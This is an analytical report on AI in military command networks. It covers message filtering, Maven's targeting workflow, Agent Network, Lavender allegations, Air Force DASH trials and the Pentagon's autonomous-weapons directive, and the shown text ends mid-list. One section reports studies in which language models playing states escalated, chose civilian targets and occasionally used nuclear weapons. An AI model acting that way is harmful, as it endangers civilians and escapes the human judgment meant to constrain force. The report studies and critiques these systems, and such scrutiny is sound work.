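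Setting the filter nevertheless involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Most filters estimate the probability *p* that a report is urgent and flag the report if *p* is above some threshold. Let *M* be the loss from missing an urgent report and *R* the loss from reading a non-urgent one. Flagging is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which puts the threshold at *R* / (*R* + *M*). A commander who thinks missing an urgent report is 99 times as bad as reading a non-urgent one should want to see any report with at least a 1 per cent chance of being urgent. A developer who tunes the same filter for overall accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent. Accuracy is also a poor guide here because a filter that flags nothing would be right about 99.8 per cent of these reports.

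The averages also don't show which reports the filter misses. A filter trained on past emergencies is most likely to miss an emergency unlike any of them, and that may be the report the staff most needed. The staff are unlikely to find out, because even if someone read 100 of the rejected reports every day, the missing one would turn up only about once in a hundred days.

A program that moves reports into a second folder is only sorting them, as long as staff have time to read that folder too and are instructed to do so. When staff stop opening it, the program decides which reports they read.

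### Petrov's report

A job can involve a decision even if its only duty is to pass on information. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. His job was to report warnings to his superiors, and he had no authority to launch anything. The system showed one missile launch from the United States, then four more.

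Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he was far from certain. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve many more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

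Petrov's formal job was to relay warnings, but he had to choose between reporting an attack and reporting a malfunction. His superiors would have had only minutes to react to a report of an attack. How much depended on his choice is uncertain, since officers further up would probably have looked for confirmation before anyone launched. His choice still counts as selecting under the counterfactual test, because a different report could have changed what his superiors did.

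If software had forwarded every alarm, somebody above Petrov would have had to make this decision, with less time and probably less knowledge of the satellites' faults. Software that suppressed the alarms it classified as false would have made the decision itself. Petrov had more room for judgement than the American duty controller in the false alarm of June 1980, who was following an instruction.

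### Summaries as alterations

Under *ACP 121(G)*, a communications centre may not change a message before sending it. If the message needs altering, it has to go back to the releasing officer. Summarising software alters every message it handles, and small changes can matter:

- A patrol reports no movement at a crossing until 04:00, when fog hid it. The summary has "no movement at the crossing".
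- A brigade tells a battalion to be prepared to attack at 06:00. The summary has "attack at 06:00", which turns a warning to get ready into an order.
- Two staffs describe the same column from the same drone film. The summary has "several reports confirm", and the reader assumes that the sources are independent.

Caveats are especially easy to lose when summaries pass through several headquarters. If each headquarters keeps a particular caveat 90 per cent of the time, the caveat will remain after three headquarters about 73 per cent of the time.

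People make the same mistakes when they summarise, and armed forces and diplomats could not work without summaries. In a 2004 text, the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Handbook Volume 5 Handbook 1* sensibly limits a Flash telegram to brief highlights and requires the sender to follow it with the details at a lower precedence. The person writing the highlights knows the whole story, and the recipient knows that more is coming. Software can come close to this if it labels its summary as machine-written, links each sentence to the message behind it and sends the originals as well. The summary shapes the decision far more when recipients act on it without the originals, or without time to open them.

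### Who may read and who may transmit

Some software affects communication without handling any particular message. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI for classifying military information in October 2026. The Pentagon is to begin using an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, on a small scale within six months. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, in which specially designated officials determine for the first time that a kind of information needs protection and how much. An August notice to industry blamed the outdated tools used by these hundreds of officials for high error rates and frequent over-classification.

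"Reference" could mean a searchable record of officials' rulings, which would mostly relay them, or a system that makes the rulings itself. If networks then used that system's labels to open or close documents to readers, the system would also authorise access. A label can determine who receives a message as effectively as an address does. If the system marked the report about the boats as releasable only to Americans, an allied battalion on the far bank would never receive it, although no officer had decided to withhold it.

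Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human mislabelling and help information flow, but warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do. Too low a label may expose a plan to an adversary, and too high a label may keep information from allies who need it. Wallin added that an adversary can combine several harmless documents to work out something sensitive. A program that judges each document separately would miss this, however good its individual judgements.

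Armed forces also ration radio spectrum, because transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other. ExecutiveGov describes Project Spectrum Strike, a Defense Innovation Unit project, as AI-enabled software that automates coordinating and approving federal spectrum use and preventing conflicts between users. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his chief information officer to support the project, as part of a push to get counter-drone equipment to operators sooner.

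Approving a frequency request gives permission, which goes beyond calculating which frequencies clash. If two bases want the same band for their drone-detecting radars and only one can have it, software that approves one request has chosen which base gets the better defence. The approval authorises only the use of a frequency. Hegseth's memorandum leaves the existing rules on operational use of counter-drone systems unchanged.

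### The objection that every network ranks traffic

Engineers can fairly object that, by this standard, every network makes decisions. Internet routers drop data when they are full, and mail programs hide spam. If armed forces count all of this as decision-making, they may apply rules meant for choosing targets to ordinary network equipment, and commanders will lose tools they need. The filter example supports the objection, because without the filter staff would miss nearly all of the urgent reports instead of one.

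The engineers are right about the tools. But saying that a ranking program selects messages implies that somebody should answer for how it selects them, not that anyone should ban it. Designers can keep the selection within limits.

One limit is that the software cannot override the sender's grade. A learned ranking could reorder messages within a grade but never move a Routine message above an Immediate one. The drawback is that officers sometimes grade badly, and the software might detect errors it could not correct. It would be better to use the software at the drafting stage, where it could suggest that a Routine report looks Immediate, or the reverse, and the releasing officer could accept or reject the suggestion before sending the message. That would also help reduce over-grading.

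Designers can also rule out deletion and ensure that every message is eventually sent, even if higher-scoring ones keep arriving. On the link that sends 10 messages a minute, they could give nine places to the highest scores and reserve one for whichever message has waited longest. Three low-scoring messages would then be left over each minute, and the reserved place would go to the oldest one waiting. By the thirtieth minute, the link would have sent all the low-scoring messages from the first ten minutes. Another 60 would still be queued, and the waits would be long.

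Finally, the software should tell the sender about delays. Under the U.S. Department of State handbook, the receiving communications centre must acknowledge a Flash message to its originator with the date and time. Acknowledging every message would make an overload worse, which is why *ACP 121(G)* discourages routine requests for confirmation of delivery. Software could notify a sender only when a message has missed the target time for its grade. The sender could then try another route, as the helicopter pilot did when he landed beside a company because he did not trust the radio link. Hegseth's memorandum applies a similar idea to counter-drone approvals. According to ExecutiveGov, staff must record and escalate delays and denials that they cannot settle quickly, and every rejected request needs a signed explanation. The same procedure could apply when spectrum software rejects a request,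 with a named person signing the explanation.

These limits suit queues better than the other operations. They do not stop a summary from altering a message, and a commander still has to decide how to weigh speed against security when choosing a path. They also do little for a reader with too much to read. If a headquarters receives all 10,000 reports on time but its staff read only the first hundred, the order on the screen matters as much as it did for the list of 200 targets. The screen should therefore show the sender's grade beside the software's score and let the reader switch back to order of arrival.

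## What do AI systems already do in military command networks, and how well?

Armed forces already use AI to find targets in pictures, match weapons to those targets, summarise intelligence and draft plans. Most of the public evidence is American. It shows fairly clearly what the software does, because suppliers demonstrate their products and officials describe them to Congress. Evidence of how well the software works is much weaker, because nearly every figure comes from someone who runs or sells the system.

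### From a picture to a strike in Maven

The main US system is the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven, which puts intelligence, maps and weapons on one screen. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could search drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. The fullest public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. A strike goes roughly like this:

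| Step | What the software does | What the person does | The software's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Labels possible targets in satellite or drone pictures with yellow boxes | Reviews the labels and picks a target | Originates |
| Matching | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares them and picks one | Selects |
| Ordering | Passes on the order | Orders the strike | Relays |
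| Checking | Shows new pictures of the place | Judges the result | Relays |

In these demonstrations, a person rather than the software authorises the strike. Palantir goes further and says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

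Palantir is right that people approve targets, at least under the procedure it has demonstrated. Its claim that people select them is harder to accept, because an analyst picks from the objects that the software has marked and may never look at a lorry without a yellow box. A different set of boxes would lead to different strikes, so Maven also selects targets under the counterfactual test.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. If 20 people split that output and worked without breaks, they could spend 72 seconds on each recommendation. Whitworth's figure describes Maven's capacity, and no headquarters has reported that rate from combat.

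Maven also includes tools built on language models. One answers questions about uploaded documents, another provides assistants that can draw on a headquarters' own data, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. Anthropic's Claude was the first model these tools used. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a government version of xAI's Grok had also run in Maven during the war with Iran.

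How staff use the language models in practice is less certain. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official credited the models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats both accounts from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and neither comes with a published measurement. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that Claude helped to prioritise potential targets. If those reports are correct, a language model has been narrowing what officers look at, which matters more than summarising what they have already chosen.

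Whitworth also announced that, by June 2026, Maven would start sending commanders one kind of intelligence report that was "100 percent machine-generated", with "no human hands" in either the writing or the distribution. The quotation appears on SoylentNews, a discussion site that reposts news articles. By contrast, after the false alarms of 1980, the commander of the American missile warning system began to release every outgoing warning himself. A daily list of ships in a harbour needs less care than a missile warning, and an officer can still question a report on arrival, but that officer would be the first person to read it.

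### What the figures from the Iran war measure

The 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, was Maven's largest test. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), or about 340 a day.

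There is little reason to doubt that Maven was widely used or that US forces struck thousands of targets, but it is unclear how much Maven contributed to the pace. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets planners had prepared before the war. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these causes.

The speed claims are harder to interpret. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later he credited them with cutting the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. At a Palantir event in March, he had said that the work shown in a demonstration used to take hours. All three claims could be true if they cover different tasks, such as adding one detection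 to a target list and agreeing a whole day's strikes, but Stanley did not define when the timing starts or stops. Any process that takes seconds leaves people hardly any time to check whether a building's description in the intelligence file is still correct.

The best comparison of staff numbers comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that they matched the output of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The difference is so large that there would still be a gain even if the measurement were quite inaccurate. But the assessment compares an exercise with a war, and matching the earlier cell's output does not show that the targets were right.

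What the public record lacks is the error side:

- how often Maven labels the wrong thing, or misses something
- how often officers reject a recommendation
- how many strikes hit something other than the intended target, and whether the software contributed

Without these, a high strike count is ambiguous, because it would also rise if staff checked less. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support this. Independent figures may also have become less likely. The article on SoylentNews cites a finding by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, that Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and closed its centre for protecting civilians.

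The old way of working also had flaws. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed more than analysts could watch, so some footage went unreviewed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has estimated that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Before Maven, people copied detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems and could mistype a coordinate each time. Maven may well make fewer mistakes per target than those staffs did, but it could still make more in total because it handles so many more targets.

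The number of Maven users has nevertheless grown, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who spoke at the conference that Harper covered. In March, the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences from 1 October. Many of these users may only look at the map, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people choose targets with Maven.

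### Agents that prepare options

In June 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, launched Agent Network. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It draws on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from Lumbra, a smaller company. The Pacific, Southern and European regional commands are partners. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

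Whether that is true depends on what "select" means. Suppose the agents read 10,000 reports about the bridge and the roads around it and offer the brigade commander three options. The commander makes the final choice, but the agents have already decided that a choice is needed and which options to offer. The Pentagon's sentence rules out a system that picks a target and fires on it, which is an important assurance, but the agents still select in the wider sense of narrowing the commander's options.

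The Pentagon has published no performance figures for Agent Network. It has promised rigorous testing, but Richard and colleagues doubt that such tests can establish much about how agents will behave in the field.

Other programmes go further into planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a prototype that the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Its makers intend it to draft operations plans and orders and to run automated wargames of the options. A system that drafts an order originates it, though the draft has no force until someone with authority issues it. Wargaming needs more care, because if the same model writes a plan and then simulates the enemy's response, a false assumption in the plan can reappear in the simulation and make the plan look better than it is.

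Most military use of agents is more mundane. Stanley reported to Congress that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, had 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 agents. A typical task is looking up a clause in the US Code. But he also listed real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. An officer who asks an agent whether a strike is lawful gets newly written advice that a lawyer may not have read.

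Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces, and the mission does not specify which decisions their software may make. In an October letter that MeriTalk quotes, the project's leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems they expand and which they cut. The value of those results will depend largely on whether the leaders count wrongly chosen targets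 as well as hits.

### Lavender, the Gospel and systems elsewhere

The most detailed allegations about AI and targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. They come from the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in 2023 and 2024. The officers described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and another called Lavender, which scores individuals on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

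According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although a check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that pace, one officer could approve the whole list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

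The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

Both sides agree that the database exists, but they dispute whether it scores people and how officers used its output. The military says that Lavender gathers existing intelligence and that analysts make the judgement about each person. If the officers are right, the software first makes that judgement and a brief check turns it into permission, so the software comes close to giving the authorisation itself. Both accounts could be accurate, since the military may be describing a rule that requires an independent examination,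 and the officers may be describing how they cut that examination to 20 seconds under pressure. Neither side has released the logs that would settle the dispute. The officers were anonymous and the military had an obvious interest in its answer, so the figures are best treated as serious allegations.

The evidence for the Gospel's output is firmer in one respect: Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that a machine had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where people had previously produced about 50 a year. Like the American strike totals, this figure measures volume.

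The tools that the sources describe in Ukraine mostly handle intelligence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets, and warns that criticism of one may not apply to the other. One of its examples is Clearview AI, which offered Ukraine its face-recognition service and claims to have collected two billion pictures of faces from Russian social media. A match produces a claim about who someone is. That may be harmless when staff identify a dead soldier for his family, but a match at a checkpoint could get someone detained or shot. Wood and colleagues call the system's reliability unclear. They also observe that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, and the same caution applies to most of the reporting on Maven.

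Tom's Hardware reports that Maven supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022, but does not specify whether these were new detections by software or targets that an American analyst had already confirmed. According to an article on SoylentNews, Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems and feed the data into two AI platforms. It is unknown how much of the target selection those platforms do.

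Drinkall notes that China has made AI in military planning a national priority, but stated priorities are weak evidence of what its headquarters use today. Park and colleagues, who work in South Korea and are designing a planning system, say that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature anyone's automated planning is.

### How usable are machine-made plans?

The US Air Force has published more than most armed forces about how well these systems perform. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, software developers work with battle managers in Las Vegas for about two weeks to build tools for one narrow task. The Air Force then compares crews working with and without the tools. Each of two sprints in 2025 had seven teams, six from industry and one from the military.

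| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon system for an identified target | Plan a sequence of actions, including routes, fuel and supporting forces |
| Time with software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Usable plans from software | On par with people overall; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
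| Usable plans from people | No figure published | 48% |

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, the source of some of the DASH 2 numbers, as saying that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster. That figure matches the difference in plans produced per second, while the time alone fell by a factor of 120.

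The number of plans produced per second matters only if the plans work, and General Claude said that not all of them did. He expected to need a human to check them for the foreseeable future. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* was more positive, reporting that the software was as accurate as people and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. The change was identified after the test, so the higher figure is an estimate.

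Checking can use up the time that the software saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking all ten of the software's plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people took to write three. If 70 per cent of the plans are usable and the officer stops at the first usable one, checking takes about three minutes on average. So the software saves a lot of time if a crew wants one workable plan, but may save none if it wants the best of the ten. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody will spend ten hours checking 300 plans, so the order in which the software lists them determines which ones people read.

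DASH 3 set a harder task and produced a more impressive result. American, British and Canadian operators worked through a simulated battle. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for people working alone. Trained crews under time pressure therefore produced more unusable plans than usable ones, and anyone who argues that a person should write the plan needs to address this result.

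The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. If seven equally good tools were each right 85 per cent of the time and each were given 30 problems, the best score would average about 93 per cent by luck alone. That effect is far too small to explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that Henley gives neither the scores for the other six teams nor the number of plans. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the people did. A headquarters that bought one of the others might have had much worse results.

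The simulation was also easier than a war. It could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Plans that assessors judged valid had not been tested against a real enemy trying to disrupt them. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs), but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, warned that language models not trained in military jargon might still produce them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That quality suits a drafting tool whose output people correct, but not a system that sends plans straight to a squadron.

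In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these tools in a follow-up called MASH. Ohlund again reported faster decisions but said that data analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). According to *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), air battle managers have no authority to carry out space or cyber operations but must still prepare information for them. Software can put an air strike and a cyber attack in the same plan, but approving that plan would not give the battle manager authority over the cyber attack.

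A later DASH event put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the Air Force designed the framework so that successful tools can move to classified networks for operational use. Those tools may therefore move quickly from a two-week sprint to a real headquarters.

### Language models in simulated crises

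DASH tests whether plans would work. Other researchers study what language models choose when they play a state in a crisis and must decide whether to negotiate, threaten or attack.

An early and influential study, Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had five language models play eight invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, tended towards arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that language models can behave this way than of how often current ones do.

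Drinkall tested newer models on targeting in 2025. He ran 90 simulations across three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, without adapting them for military use. He measured how often each model targeted civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and dual-use objects, which have both civilian and military uses. He also scored the civilian casualties that the models accepted.

All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may become more tolerant of harm as a session goes on, or the simulated wars may have become more violent by then, which might push human players in the same direction.

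Park and colleagues describe more recent studies with stronger models, in which Claude, GPT and Gemini played opposing national leaders or worked through scenarios based on the conflict between Iran and Israel. They take the results as a sign that such models can reason strategically about complex conflicts. That may be so, but a model can reason fluently about an opponent and still tend to escalate, so better reasoning does not resolve Drinkall's concern.

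These results don't predict what Maven or Agent Network will do, and Drinkall makes no such prediction for military systems. The models in the simulations acted directly, whereas in Maven's demonstrations a person orders each strike. Military versions may also have extra training and restrictions. Scale AI, for example, sells a version of Llama 3 tuned for military planning. That tuning could have removed or worsened the behaviour Drinkall found in a related model. The models also had nothing at stake in the game and may have treated it as fiction. A simulation that leaves out the lawyers, allies and superiors who can object to a commander's decisions will tend to overstate the danger. It may also understate the danger by leaving out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

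The differences between models are probably the most useful finding for buyers of such software, because they do not depend on the simulation being realistic in every detail. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. Palantir advertises that its platform can run on many different models, and the Pentagon has been looking for alternatives to Claude since falling out with Anthropic over contract terms. Replacing the model could change which targets and options appear on the screen even if the interface stays the same, so staff would have good reason to repeat their tests after every replacement.

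## Which functions do national rules and supplier contracts allow in conventional war?

The main American rule on AI in conventional war is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers only part of the targeting and planning software now in use, and Congress has not passed a law that lists the functions AI may perform. Suppliers also set limits by contract, and a dispute over two such limits reached the federal courts in 2026.

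### What counts as selecting a target

The US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A weapon that selects and attacks its own targets once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

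Suppose the operator who filmed the column near the bridge marks those twelve vehicles and fires missiles that home in on them. The missiles are semi-autonomous because a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group. If the operator instead sends a munition to circle over the road and attack any tank of a certain model, the munition is autonomous because a tank model is a general class.

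In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may still do the following:

- acquire, track and identify potential targets
- cue potential targets to the operator, which means drawing attention to them
- put selected targets in order of priority
- decide when to fire
- guide the weapon onto the target at the end of its flight

The list is not exhaustive. The condition is that the operator keeps control over the decision to select each target or group.

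These functions do much more than relay information. Software that cues an operator to three of fifty vehicles narrows what the operator looks at, so it counts as selecting under the counterfactual test. The directive instead treats the operator as selecting, because the operator makes the final choice.

The item on priority covers only the ranking of targets that an operator has already selected. The list is open-ended, though, so it probably also allows a program to rank candidates before anyone has chosen among them.

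The classification also depends on intention and procedure. A missile that locks on to its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in its seeker's view. If a crew fired it carelessly into a crowded strait, it might hit a ship that nobody had selected, but it would still officially be classified as semi-autonomous.

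### Judgment rather than control

Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive's glossary does not define the phrase.

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who studies the road, checks that no civilians are using it and sends the tank-hunting munition there for an hour may have exercised enough judgment, even though the munition then selects which tank to attack.

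Other parts of the directive partly specify what the phrase requires. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or prompt for further input. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

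The standard's vagueness is useful because a ship's missile defence with seconds to act needs different supervision from a drone with hours to spare. But it also makes the standard hard to fail, and the officials who decide whether the level of judgment is appropriate work for the department seeking the weapon.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

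At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing it. At the second, they check that tests and training have shown operators can exercise judgment, that a legal review is complete, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon goes through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

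Many weapons are exempt:

| Use of the weapon | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No |
| Supervised defence of a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, aimed only at equipment | No |
| Supervised defence of deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, aimed only at equipment | No |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Munition that hunts any tank of a given model | Yes |
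| Autonomous weapon that selects people as targets | Yes |

The ship's automatic missile defence discussed earlier is therefore exempt. An autonomous weapon that targets people always needs the review, but a semi-autonomous weapon may target people without it.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The requirements for human judgment and testing still apply, but the three officials no longer check in advance that they are met. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that states the reason and the expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing after any change to the directive and, until the end of 2029, annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

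It is unclear how often officials have used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps no programme had reached that stage, or designers had left target selection to an operator, partly to avoid the review. Some reviews may also have been secret.

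The 2023 revision made the process easier to follow. Breaking Defense reported that it lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban any weapon. It requires an official who wants an autonomous weapon to get certain approvals, and a defense secretary could rewrite the whole policy without a vote in Congress.

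### The targeting tool that is not a weapon

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a tool that ranks targets may fall outside it. Suppose such a tool lists 200 targets, an officer accepts the first one, and a crew fires a homing missile at it. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target. If the tool does not count as a weapon system, it needs no senior review. The whole process would then comply with the directive, even though software found the target, described it and ranked it first.

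One could reply that the tool is part of the weapon system. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes the related equipment, services and people that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. That definition might cover a ship's fire-control computer, but it is harder to apply to a program such as Maven, which serves aircraft, artillery and missiles that can all fire without it.

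If engineers connected the ranking tool to the missile launcher so that the top-ranked target went to the missile without anyone's approval, the combination would be an autonomous weapon and need the review. An officer's approval keeps it out of the review, but the directive does not set a minimum time for that approval or list what the officer must look at. Under the definition, the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described would be enough.

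Other rules apply to the tool. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover all of its AI and require that systems be traceable and reliable and that people can switch them off. The officer must obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. Cyber tools are also outside the directive. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies governed them.

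A newer law, the fiscal 2026 act, may narrow the gap. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it requires the Pentagon to write a standard assessment framework for its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, which plainly includes Maven. A program used only by a targeting cell of 20 people would not qualify, even if many strikes depended on it. Congress set no minimum performance standard, so the Pentagon will decide what performance is acceptable.

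### Should the Pentagon rewrite the definitions?

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development, testified in May 2026 that the directive needs updating. An update could tighten or relax the rules. In his January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. That suggests a faster review with fewer steps.

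People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. There is a good case for keeping their core, because they describe what a weapon does rather than how it works, and so fit a missile from 2012 and a drone that runs a language model equally well. Senators have already copied the definitions into bills, and a new definition would probably reopen arguments about which existing missiles count as autonomous.

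The case for change is strongest for software that is updated often. A developer may retrain a model every few weeks, but the directive requires a new review only if the result differs "substantially" from what the officials approved. It is unclear from that word how many small updates add up to a substantial difference.

The rules on autonomous weapons don't cover tools that rank targets. A separate rule for targeting tools would close that gap better than a broader definition of a weapon, with checks that depend on how directly a tool's output leads to a strike. Broadening the definition would be a mistake, because if it included any software that narrows an officer's choice, three senior Pentagon officials would have to review even map filters.

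### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of this into law, in its draft of the defence policy act for fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a committee vote of 18–9. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems under the draft would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
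- include a way to intervene or terminate
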